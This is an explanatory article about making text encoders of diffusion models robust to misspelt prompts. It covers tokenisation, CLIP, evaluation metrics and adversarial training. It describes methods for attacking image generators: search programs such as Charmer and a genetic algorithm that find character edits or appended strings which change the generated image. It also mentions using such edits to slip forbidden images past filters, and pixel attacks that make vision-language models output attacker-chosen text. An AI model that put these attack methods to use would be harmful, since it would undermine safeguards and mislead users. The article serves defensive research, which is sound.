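# Robust text encoders for diffusion models: protection against perturbed prompts and the effect on clean image quality

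## How does a diffusion model read a prompt, and how are its images scored?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, each guided by the prompt. A network called the text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and the separate network that removes the noise receives only these vectors. A few altered characters that a human reader would skip over can change the vectors so much that the picture shows something else altogether. A robust text encoder has been retrained so that a misspelt prompt produces nearly the same vectors as the correct one. It replaces the standard encoder, and the rest of the image model stays the same.

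Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) wrote the central study of such encoders, *Robustness in Both Domains*. They trained encoders with their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), and tested them in two openly available generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD-1.5) and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Both generators are older than those of 2026, so results on them apply to current systems only to the extent that those systems process prompts similarly.

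### From letters to tokens

One caption in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, reads "A big burly grizzly bear is show with grass in the background." ("Is show" is the annotator's error.) Before any neural network runs, a program called the tokeniser splits the caption into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. For SD-1.5, the list has 49,408 entries and a prompt can fill at most 77 positions, according to the configuration in ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder*.

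The tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, according to the documentation for Keras' *CLIPTokenizer*. This method builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters, finding the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adding that pair as a new entry, and repeating until the vocabulary is full. The tokeniser then applies the same merges in the same order to each prompt, so frequent words become single tokens and rare strings stay in several pieces. Which strings are split can look arbitrary. In the language-model tokeniser examined in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 127 is one token, while 677 is two.

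A typing error usually pushes a word across that line. One of the perturbed captions in the LEAF study has "stan3s" where the original has "stands", a single letter replaced. The tokeniser in question cuts the text wherever letters meet a digit or a punctuation mark, before it tries any merges, so the word arrives in three parts:

- clean: stands
- perturbed: stan | 3 | s

Two edits to the bear caption changed "grizzly" to "griezly" and "grass" to "g?rass". The tokeniser splits text on either side of a question mark, so the encoder receives "g", "?" and whatever tokens the merges produce from "rass". "Griezly" contains only letters, so it has no forced split, but it isn't in the tokeniser's vocabulary and must be built from shorter pieces.

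A person restores these words without noticing. The encoder has much less information to work with, because each token is only an index into a table of vectors. The vector for "stan" doesn't record its spelling or the four letters it shares with "stands". The extra tokens also move every word after them further along the sequence.

### The encoder and its two outputs

The text encoders of SD-1.5 and SDXL come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pulled the vectors for an image and its caption towards the same direction and pushed the vectors for mismatched pairs apart. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. Labels such as ViT-L/14 describe the image encoder (a "large" vision transformer that divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels),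 but they are also used for the text encoder trained with it.

In the text encoder, each token's vector passes through a stack of layers (12 in SD-1.5) that mix information between positions. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In the perturbed bear caption, the vectors for "A big burly" are therefore identical to those in the clean caption, while the vectors from "griezly" onwards can differ.

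The text encoder produces two outputs, the token states and the pooled embedding. The token states are one vector per token position, which for SD-1.5 makes a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. The pooled embedding is a single vector for the whole text, taken from the end-of-text marker, the first position that comes after every word of the prompt. The loading code that Abad Rocamora and colleagues publish with their encoders returns both, as "last_hidden_state" and "pooled_output". CLIP is trained by comparing pooled embeddings with images. The token states are a by-product of that training, which designers of image generators then put to use.

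SD-1.5 feeds its image network only the token states, which are the non-pooled output of the ViT-L/14 text encoder (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). SDXL runs the prompt through two encoders, CLIP ViT-L and the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, takes the token states from the next-to-last layer of each, and joins them end to end (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives the widths as 768 and 1280, so each joined vector has 2048 numbers. According to the same *SDXL* paper, the model also combines the pooled embedding of the bigG encoder with information about image size and cropping, and adds the result to the signal that indicates to the image network how much noise remains.

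LEAF's training objective compares one pooled embedding per sentence, and so does the search that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used to find damaging edits. SD-1.5's image network never receives that embedding, so it is only a proxy for the token states that the network does read. Two prompts could have very similar pooled embeddings and still differ in the token states for "bear" or "grass". The two outputs come from the same layers and will tend to change together, but how closely they do so has to be measured. High similarity between pooled embeddings therefore doesn't establish that the image is right, which has to be checked on the images themselves.

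### From token states to a picture

Both generators work on compressed images rather than on pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and can restore it, shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so SD-1.5 represents a 512 by 512 pixel image as a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Generation begins with a grid of random noise. A second network, the UNet, estimates the noise in the grid, the sampler removes part of it, and the cycle repeats; Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for their sample images. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

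The text enters through cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built into several layers of the UNet. Write $\tau(y)$ for the table of token states of prompt $y$ and $\varphi(z_t)$ for the UNet's current description of the noisy grid at step $t$. The layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

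$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

The three $W$ matrices are learned, and $d$ is the width of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Each region of the image has a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each token has a key and a value. The product $QK^\top$ measures how well every region matches every token. The softmax turns each region's matches into weights that sum to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment, which determines which parts of the text influence which regions of the image.

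The encoder runs once per prompt, while the UNet consults its output at every step. If the token states for "bear" have moved to somewhere unfamiliar, no later step brings a correction, because no other record of the prompt exists. A standard sampling technique, classifier-free guidance, adds to the effect. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $D(x;\sigma,c)$, and one without it, $D(x;\sigma)$, where $x$ is the noisy grid, $\sigma$ the noise level and $c$ the text conditioning. It then combines them as

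$$D^w(x;\sigma,c)=(1+w)\,D(x;\sigma,c)-w\,D(x;\sigma),$$

with a guidance strength $w\ge 0$. This exaggerates whatever the text contributes, and it exaggerates a wrong contribution as readily as a right one.

The image also depends on the random seed, a number that sets the starting noise. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different image, for example with another pose or background, or occasionally with an object missing.

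### CLIPScore in its two forms

Most studies of prompt robustness, LEAF included, judge images by CLIPScore, which rests on cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Hessel and colleagues proposed the CLIP score in *CLIPScore* (2021) to judge captions for a given photograph without human-written reference captions, and on that task it agreed with human ratings better than older measures did. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment* (2025) gives the formula as 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of image and caption, with negative values set to zero. Researchers later used the score to judge generated images against a fixed caption.

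Abad Rocamora and colleagues report two versions of CLIPScore. The text-to-image version compares the generated image with the clean caption, even when the generator received a perturbed one. The image-to-image version compares the generated image with the MS-COCO photograph that the caption describes. They compute both with a separate CLIP model, ViT-B/16, which is not part of either generator. Their scores use a different scale from the original formula, apparently cosine similarity times 100. With the standard encoder and clean prompts, SD-1.5 averages 31.5 on the text version and 73.3 on the image version, so a text score near 31.5 is normal for this model. Scores for individual images vary around these averages by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

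The image version can penalise a faithful picture because a photograph contains much that its caption leaves out. A generated bear on grass, for example, loses points if the photographed bear faces the other way. The text version avoids this but inherits CLIP's poor handling of sentence structure. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes metrics of this type as bag-of-words matchers: they detect that a bear and some grass are present but do poorly on who does what to whom, or which object has which colour. A CLIP model is also scoring a generator built on a CLIP model. The scoring model receives correctly spelt text, which removes the most obvious danger, but the two could still share blind spots about what the thing a word names looks like.

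### Other scores

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two whole collections of images, real and generated. An image classifier, Inception, turns each picture into a vector, and the score measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie, using their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ ($r$ for real, $g$ for generated):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

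A lower FID is better. A rise in FID can show that a retrained encoder has made the images, as a set, less varied or less like photographs. FID doesn't depend on the prompts, so shuffling the images among the captions leaves the score unchanged. It has also been a poor measure of image quality for these models. Podell and colleagues found that SDXL had the worst FID of the three Stable Diffusion versions they compared on 10,000 MS-COCO captions, but people in their user study chose an SDXL image about 85% of the time and an SD-1.5 image about 8%.

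Human-preference scores come from models trained on records of which images people preferred or how they rated them. These models include PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, which *CulturalFrames* (2025) explains is a CLIP model fine-tuned on such data. The scores reflect both how good an image looks and how well it matches the prompt, but combine the two into one number. If the prompt asks for a bear, a good-looking image of a footballer may therefore regain some of the score it loses for showing the wrong subject.

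Question-answering methods score an image by asking questions about it to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. TIFA and DSG break the caption into many small questions (is there a bear? is there grass?) and count the answers that agree with the caption. VQAScore asks a single question about the whole caption and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Of the scores described here, only those based on small questions show which element is missing. Most question-answering methods assume that the right answer is always "yes", which Ramos and colleagues identified as a cause of errors on captions with a negation. One such method, Soft-TIFA, was right only 19% of the time on these captions. The assumption does little harm when checking for a missing bear, because the right answer is "yes" for any subject that should be in the picture.

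### Agreement with human judgement

Ramos and colleagues compiled rank correlations between these scores and human ratings on three benchmarks, taking some correlations from their own runs and others from earlier publications. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks the images exactly as people do.

| Score | Type | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | embedding similarity | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
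| PickScore | human preference | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| ImageReward | human preference | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| DSG, 2025 judge model | many questions | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| VQAScore, original judge model | one question | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore, 2025 judge model | one question | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

CLIPScore ranks last in every column. The two VQAScore rows differ only in the vision-language model that answers the question, and the newer model does better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. A question-answering score therefore means little unless the study says which vision-language model it used.

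The ranking does not hold in every study. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared scores with human ratings on compositional prompts, which combine several objects, attributes and relations. CLIPScore was again never among the best, but HPS and ImageReward often were, and question-answering scores were not generally better than the others. When a correct image requires factual knowledge, the scores barely correlate with human labels. In *KnowVis* (2026), the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22 for CLIPScore and from 0.03 to 0.25 for VQAScore.

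The evidence against CLIPScore is even clearer for image quality. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), models edited images repeatedly and people rated the results. Human quality scores fell by 44% on average, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on that study's scale. A steady CLIPScore on clean prompts is therefore weak evidence that a new encoder has preserved image quality.

Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any automatic metric can match their scores. In *CulturalFrames*, which used prompts that depend on cultural knowledge, the correlation between human raters was only 0.42 for the overall score, and the best automatic metric reached 0.31. Given this disagreement, a correlation of 0.3 is less poor than it sounds.

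All of these benchmarks also test finer distinctions than the one at issue here. Telling a picture of a bear from a picture of a footballer is about as coarse a distinction as possible, and CLIP was trained on exactly this sort of match between caption and content. CLIPScore therefore very probably falls when the subject disappears, but a fall in the average score doesn't show that subjects have disappeared. Suppose that an image with the wrong subject scores 15 points below a good one. An average loss of 3 points could then mean that one image in five has lost its subject, or that every image has become slightly worse and none has lost it. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) likewise criticizes CLIP-based scores in general for merging distinct failures, such as a missing object and a wrongly assigned attribute, into one figure.

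### A definition of topic drift that can be checked

The term "topic drift" comes from a remark by Abad Rocamora and colleagues about their sample images. When two characters in each caption were altered, SD-1.5 with the standard encoder generated a footballer for the bear caption, a lizard for a caption about a woman on skis, and a gun for a caption about a group photo. They write that with their own encoder, the generation "does not drift in topic so much". They marked each sample image as a null, partial or total match. A "null" match is close to topic drift, while a "partial" match can involve errors as different as a missing window and the wrong number of teddy bears.

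Topic drift occurs when the generated image shows a different subject from the one the clean prompt names. Checking for it requires writing down the subject before generating any images, at a fixed level of generality. If the subject is "bear", then a black bear in place of a grizzly, a bear without grass, or two teddy bears where the caption asks for three are all errors of detail. For the caption "Bedroom scene with a bookcase, blue comforter and window", the subject is the bedroom, so an image of a bedroom with a red comforter has not drifted. A bear with five legs is still a bear, with a rendering flaw. The altered prompt must also mean the same thing to a human reader as the clean one, since a model is not wrong to draw a different subject if the prompt asks for it.

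In practice, a model can produce well-formed objects and still fail to match the prompt. In *Imag-Eval*, where people annotated the images, DALL-E 3 produced whole and physically plausible objects in 99% of its images on the most demanding prompts, but got the number of objects right in only 42% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash got the number right in 70% of cases but produced more malformed images.

Random variation needs a control, because some images miss their subject even when the prompt is clean. Let $m(p,s)$ be 1 if the image from prompt $p$ with seed $s$ shows the subject and 0 if it does not. For a clean prompt $p$, its perturbed version $p'$ and $n$ seeds, the drift that the edit itself causes is

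$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\bigl[m(p,s)-m(p',s)\bigr].$$

Using the same seeds on both sides gives each pair of images the same starting noise, but the pictures will still differ, and a single pair proves little. *Imag-Eval* generated every image with one seed because annotating more would have cost too much, and lists this as a limitation.

Cost is also the reason to let a vision-language model judge whether an image shows, for example, a bear. The closest test of such a judge is in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), where the model checked whether an unwanted concept had stayed out of the picture and agreed with human annotators on 91% of 120 images. If the judge's errors fall equally on both encoders being compared, they will shrink a real difference between the two more than they will create a false one. People can test that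 condition by checking a sample of images. It is harder to automate judgments of whether objects are complete and coherent. The automatic judges that Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque tried rarely agreed with people on this more than 70% of the time.

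## What do small changes to a prompt do to the image?

Random misspellings barely lower the average match between image and caption where researchers have measured it, but a few character changes chosen by a search program can lower it by a quarter. Interpreting a claim about how fragile an image generator is therefore requires knowing how many characters changed and how the tester chose them.

### Counting edits

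Researchers measure the size of a change with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Replacing one "z" in "grizzly" to get "griezly" is one edit, and so is inserting a question mark into "grass" to get "g?rass". The bear caption with both changes is therefore at distance 2 from the original. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "garss" for "grass", counts as two edits.

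A program computes the distance by filling in a table. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of text $a$ and the first $j$ characters of text $b$. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and

$$d(i,j)=\min\bigl\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\bigr\}.$$

The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match, in which case nothing needs replacing.

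The edit budget $k$ is the largest edit distance from the clean prompt that a tester allows. With $k=2$, the tester may use any text one or two edits away. The budget doesn't adjust for the prompt's length. Two edits damage at most a few of the twelve words in the bear caption, but they can garble both words of "red bus". The budget also ignores meaning, so "beer" and "be#r" both count as one edit from "bear".

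### Random typos and worst-case edits

A model can withstand random typos and still fail on worst-case edits, because there are thousands of ways to make even one edit. The bear caption has 62 characters, which gives 62 places to delete or replace a character and 63 places to insert one. With the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, that makes just under 12,000 different texts at distance 1, and roughly 70 million at distance 2. Suppose that 12 of the 12,000 make the bear disappear from the picture. A typist who makes one random slip has about a one in a thousand chance of losing the bear, while a program that tries the options systematically will probably find one of the 12.

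Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the worst-case edit through the text encoder. For a clean prompt $S$ with pooled embedding $f(S)$, they look for the perturbed prompt $S'$ that solves

$$\min_{S'}\ \text{sim}\bigl(f(S),f(S')\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k,\;\; S'\in\mathcal{C}(S),$$

where $\mathcal{C}(S)$ is the set of texts that a rule about meaning allows. Their search program, Charmer, tests the positions in the sentence and then tries characters at the most promising ones. It doesn't go through all 70 million options, so the true worst case may be somewhat worse than the one it reports.

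With the standard encoder, images match their prompts less closely after each increase in the number of edits. On the MS-COCO captions, the average text-to-image CLIPScore of SD-1.5 falls from 31.5 to 27.5 after one edit, 23.0 after two and 17.4 after four. For SDXL, it falls from 31.9 to 28.3, 24.7 and 19.1. The spread between SD-1.5's images doubles from 2.9 points on clean prompts to 5.8 at two edits, which suggests that some images lose far more than others. SD-1.5's filter for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content also flags more images, with the share rising from 0.6% to 2.7% at four edits. Scores fall less on captions from a second collection, Flickr30k, where two edits lower SD-1.5's score by about 17%, compared with 27% on MS-COCO.

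Which kind of edit matters depends on the use. Someone who types prompts for their own pictures will make random typos. Worst-case edits matter when a person wants the system to fail, for instance to get a forbidden image past a filter. They are also a convenient stress test, but they only show that a damaging edit exists. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't establish how robust the model is in general.

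### Five characters, found with the encoder alone

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduced the idea of using the text encoder to search for damaging prompts. An earlier attack had needed 10,000 queries to the image generator for each one. The new attack used only the CLIP text encoder, which is public and runs much faster than the generator. It added a meaningless string of up to five characters to the end of a prompt, chosen to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the clean prompt.

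The study compared three ways of searching for five characters to append to a prompt. The greedy method picks the five characters that individually do the most harm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the choice of tokens as a continuous problem and follows the gradient for 100 steps. The genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate strings, alters them at random and retains the most harmful, for 50 rounds. The baseline was five random characters. The attacks targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the same text encoder as SD-1.5. ChatGPT wrote 20 prompts describing simple scenes, and the model generated ten images for each.

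The average CLIP score on clean prompts was 0.277 (27.7 on the scale that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use). It fell to 0.271 with random characters, 0.255 with greedy search, 0.226 with PGD and 0.203 with the genetic algorithm. Five random characters therefore reduced the score by about 2%, while the five chosen by the genetic algorithm reduced it by 27%. Both strings are meaningless to a reader and sit at the end of the prompt, so the presence of junk there explains very little of the larger drop.

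Twenty prompts is a small sample, and an average score doesn't measure how often images drift off topic, but the sample images show that it happens. For "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the genetic algorithm found a string made of a capital E, a dollar sign, a 9, a backslash and an apostrophe, which replaced the bicycle with something like a robot. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into *WALL-E*, the title of a film about a robot. They tested this by adding only "E", then "WALLE", then "-E", generating ten images each from the same seeds. The scores hardly changed (0.297, 0.291 and 0.285, against 0.293 for the clean prompt), while the full string lowered the score to 0.217. The film title therefore explained at most a small part of the effect, which nobody could have predicted from the string's appearance.

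In the bicycle example, the vector for "bicycle" was exactly the same in both prompts. CLIP's text encoder passes information only forwards, so text added at the end can't alter the token states of earlier words. An unchanged vector for the subject is evidently not enough to keep the subject in the picture. The only positions that could change were those after "wall", which hold the added characters, the end-of-text marker and the filler that pads the prompt to 77 positions. In a short prompt, these positions make up most of the UNet's text input.

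Zhuang and colleagues also tried to remove one object without changing the rest of the scene. To target "a young man" in "A snake and a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", encoded each with and without that ending, and subtracted one vector from the other. They kept only the dimensions that shifted in the same direction in all ten pairs, then searched for five characters that changed the prompt's embedding along those dimensions. The average match between the image and the target object fell from 0.229 to 0.186 when the genetic algorithm chose the characters, and to 0.223 when they were random. This variant is more worrying for topic drift because an image missing only its subject can still look like a reasonable response to the prompt.

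### Realistic errors, judged by their images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao and colleagues, 2023) restricts its search to mistakes that people could plausibly make: typos, look-alike characters (such as "1" for "l") and spellings that sound the same. This excludes strings such as "C63RR" at the end of a prompt. The study uses 50 prompts generated by a language model and 50 captions from SBU, a collection of captioned photographs.

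Their search also targeted the generated images rather than the encoder's vectors, treating the whole model as a black box. Because the same prompt yields different images from different seeds, they compared the distribution of images from the clean prompt with the distribution from the perturbed one, and favoured edits that increased the difference. This takes far more computation than Zhuang's method but directly measures the effect on the images.

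Gao and colleagues varied the share of words that the search could alter and plotted the scores beside a random baseline, but did not tabulate them. They reported that their attacks worked on popular generators, including Stable Diffusion, but that edits they made by hand often failed to change the image. That fits the random baseline in Zhuang's experiment and suggests that even a deliberate attacker does badly without a search.

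They also concluded that their attack does not act only on the encoder. The text enters the model only through the encoder, so if the encoder gave identical token states for the clean and the perturbed prompt, the same seed would produce the identical image. But the encoder's outputs are never quite identical, and the UNet determines how much a given shift in them affects the image. Some large shifts may leave it unchanged while some small ones ruin it, and a search that compares only encoder vectors will miss those small shifts.

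Repairing the encoder is still a sensible defence, since every spelling error has to pass through it. But an attacker who tests edits by the images they produce, as Gao and colleagues did, might find some that a search based on the encoder's output would miss.

### Newer generators

Both 2023 studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which few people would now choose for new work. The later tests cover better models but are less demanding.

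*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) has the widest comparison, covering eight generators released in 2023 and 2024. Image descriptions were altered by a program or a language model in ways meant to preserve the sentence's structure and meaning. The changes were not selected to do the most harm. CLIPScores hardly changed. Playground v2.5 had the largest drop, from 33.6 to 32.3, while DALL-E 3 and CogView-3-Plus scored slightly higher on the altered descriptions than on the originals.

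| Study | Generator | Change to the prompt | Change in CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 random characters added | −2% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 characters added, genetic search | −27% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | SD-1.5 | 1 edit, search | −13% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | SD-1.5 | 2 edits, search | −27% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | SDXL | 2 edits, search | −23% |
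| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | Playground v2.5 | mixed changes, no search | −4% |
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | mixed changes, no search | −3% |
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | FLUX 1.1 Pro | mixed changes, no search | 0% |
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | DALL-E 3 | mixed changes, no search | +1% |

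The differences between rows in the table may reflect whether a study searched for damaging prompt changes, rather than progress from old models to new ones. The rows split equally well by search and by model age, and the one old model also tested with random changes did as well on them as the newer models. The prompts and types of change also differ between studies, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

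*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* also gives each model a robustness score, based on the absolute difference between the CLIPScores before and after the prompt is changed. All eight models score between 93% and 95%. Since the average CLIPScore rose for DALL-E 3 and barely moved for FLUX 1.1 Pro, most of the missing 5 to 7% presumably comes from increases and decreases in individual scores that cancel out in the average. A new random seed alone could cause these, and only a control with unaltered descriptions would separate the effect of the seed from that of the changed prompt.

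Individual failures are easy to find on newer models. Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the prompt "An image of dog in black" and got a dog. They removed two letters, leaving "An image of dg in blak", and got a person. They also made four edits ("Am", "adlt", "gil" and "bue") to an SDXL prompt about a blonde girl with blue eyes. The image kept its subject but was no longer in a realistic style. Only the dog example is a case of topic drift, and even that is uncertain because there is only one image per prompt.

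The same two researchers prefer to leave the text encoder out of such tests because, they argue, its weaknesses obscure those of the image network. They disturbed the encoder's output directly in Stable Diffusion 3, multiplying the vectors of some tokens by random noise, and found that disturbing 10% of the tokens could distort the image completely. The noise had a standard deviation of 100, a far larger disturbance than a misspelling is likely to cause. The result shows that an extreme disturbance can make the image network fail, but not whether a typo can.

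The most recent evidence on deliberate attacks is *RT2I-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,439 adversarial prompts that produce mismatched or attacker-chosen images across a wide range of systems. Newer generators therefore remain open to attack. But the benchmark includes much more than character edits, and success with a freely composed prompt is little evidence of what changing two letters can do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for attacks under a small edit budget on SD-1.5 and SDXL. Repeating that search on the generators of 2026, with random edits tested alongside, would settle how vulnerable they are to small changes.

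### When is an altered prompt still the same prompt?

A count of wrong images is meaningful only if the images are actually wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on SD-1.5 with two edits per prompt, without requiring the edits to preserve meaning, and then looked through the results. Searches for the most damaging edit tend to turn one word into another. The bear in one caption became a "grizzly beer" with "brass in the background", and a stop sign became a shop sign. The model drew what the new words described, so these images were not mistakes, and a robust encoder that still produced the bear would have failed to follow the prompt.

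Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks in Text-to-Image Generation*, had met the same problem with an older type of image generator, the generative adversarial network, which also reads its prompt through a text encoder. They found that a single changed character could turn one word into another and put a different object in the picture. Their remedy is the semantic constraint: an edit may not create a new English word. If $W(S)$ is the set of dictionary words in a text, a perturbed prompt $S'$ is valid only if

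$$W(S')\subseteq W(S).$$

A program splits both prompts into words, looks each one up in a list and rejects the edit if the perturbed prompt contains a listed word that the clean prompt lacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted the rule for their image tests, with the English word list from NLTK, a standard toolkit for processing text. They printed five captions attacked with and without it:

| Clean prompt | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
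|---|---|---|
| grizzly bear … grass | grizzly beer … brass | !rizzly bear … grads |
| stop sign … upside-down | shop sign … up!ide-down | scop sign … mountedaupside-down |
| Three teddy bears … together | Tree teddy beans … together | 8hree teddy bears … toge,ther |
| bananas sitting … wooden table | bandanas sitting … aawooden table | bananas sitti-g … woodenitable |
| a person riding … on a wave | a person riding … on a pave | a person riding … on a waze |

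The captions in the right-hand column are clearly better. A reader can work out the original wording of nearly all of them, and nobody would read the fourth as a request for headscarves. But the examples don't show how often an unrestricted search changes the meaning, or how often a restricted one still does.

Some words get through because the list doesn't contain them. "Grads" is one, and in the bear caption it could reasonably mean graduates in the background. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give "smurf", one edit away from "surf", as another example. The table has two more candidates that they don't discuss. "Scop" is an old word for a poet, and Waze is a navigation app. CLIP learned from web captions, where brand names and cartoon characters are common, so its vocabulary of meaningful strings is larger than any dictionary's.

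The rule also fails to exclude edits that destroy a meaning without creating a new one. Replacing the first letter of "cat" with a question mark gives "?at", which the rule allows, but no reader could tell whether the user wanted a cat, a bat, a hat or a rat. Short words are especially vulnerable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list studies that address the problem by protecting short words, leaving the first and last letters alone or allowing only replacements by neighbouring keys. These rules give more natural typos but also need a check for real words, since "b" is next to "n" on the keyboard and one slip turns "bear" into "near".

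The constraint also excludes errors that people really make. It rules out "a grizzly bare" because "bare" is a new English word in the prompt, though readers can tell that the writer meant "bear". A test with the constraint therefore doesn't cover misspellings that are themselves words, such as "desert" for "dessert".

The procedure that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print also differs from the rule they describe. It counts the English words in both texts and accepts a single edit only if the count goes down. This is mostly stricter than the described rule, because it rejects edits that leave the count unchanged, even if they create no new word. But it is looser about deleted spaces. Changing "surf board" to "surfboard" lowers the count, so the edit passes even if the dictionary lists "surfboard". That merger is harmless, but the procedure would also let "a board" become "aboard", which changes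 the meaning.

Despite its gaps, a rule about characters can preserve a prompt's meaning more easily than a rule about whole words could. Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited themselves to character edits because, in a study they cite, 56.5% of attacks that replaced words or word pieces changed the meaning of the sentence.

Some prompts contain deliberate misspellings, such as a request for a shop sign with a spelling mistake. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque included such prompts in their 2026 tests of text drawn inside images. The generators did worse on them than on correctly spelt text at most levels of difficulty, and in 30% of cases they wrote a different misspelling from the one requested. For these prompts, an encoder that treated the misspelt word exactly like the correct one would discard the spelling the user asked for.

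## How is a text encoder trained to ignore small spelling changes?

Training adjusts the encoder's weights until each misspelt caption produces nearly the same vector as the correctly spelt one. Training on random misspellings helps, but few of them do much harm, so a search program looks for a damaging edit to every caption at every training step. This method, called adversarial training, is the most prominent defence against manipulated inputs in image recognition.

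### Two nested problems

Let $L(\theta;S,S')$ measure how badly an encoder with weights $\theta$ handles the altered caption $S'$, given that it should treat it like the clean caption $S$. Adversarial training on captions $S_1,\dots,S_n$ solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{S_i'\in\mathcal{N}(S_i)}\ L(\theta;S_i,S_i'),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(S_i)$ is the set of permitted alterations. The inner problem holds the weights fixed and changes the text to make the loss as large as possible. The outer problem holds the altered texts fixed and changes the weights to make the loss smaller. After any change to the weights, a different edit may be the worst one, so the program has to search again before each update. Most of the computing time goes into this repeated search.

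Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, motivates solving the two problems in turn. When one edit gives a strictly higher loss than every other, the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope for that edit alone. A training step can therefore compute the loss on only the edit that the search found, without the other 12,000 or so, and still move the weights in the right direction. This holds exactly only if the search has found the true maximum. LEAF's search is approximate, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the theorem as motivation for their procedure, not as a guarantee.

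### FARE, the version for images

LEAF's training objective comes from a method for the other half of CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted to protect vision-language models such as LLaVA, which process pictures with CLIP's image encoder. By changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, an attacker can make such a model reply with a text of the attacker's choice, for example a web link. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), retrains the image encoder $g$ to minimise

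$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert g(z)-g_0(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

In this formula, $x$ is the clean picture, $z$ is the altered one and $g_0$ is the original encoder, whose weights stay frozen. The condition under the maximum limits how far each pixel's colour values may move. Schlarmann and colleagues used limits of 2/255 and 4/255, or two and four levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They solved the inner maximisation with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step shifts all pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any that went too far back within the limit.

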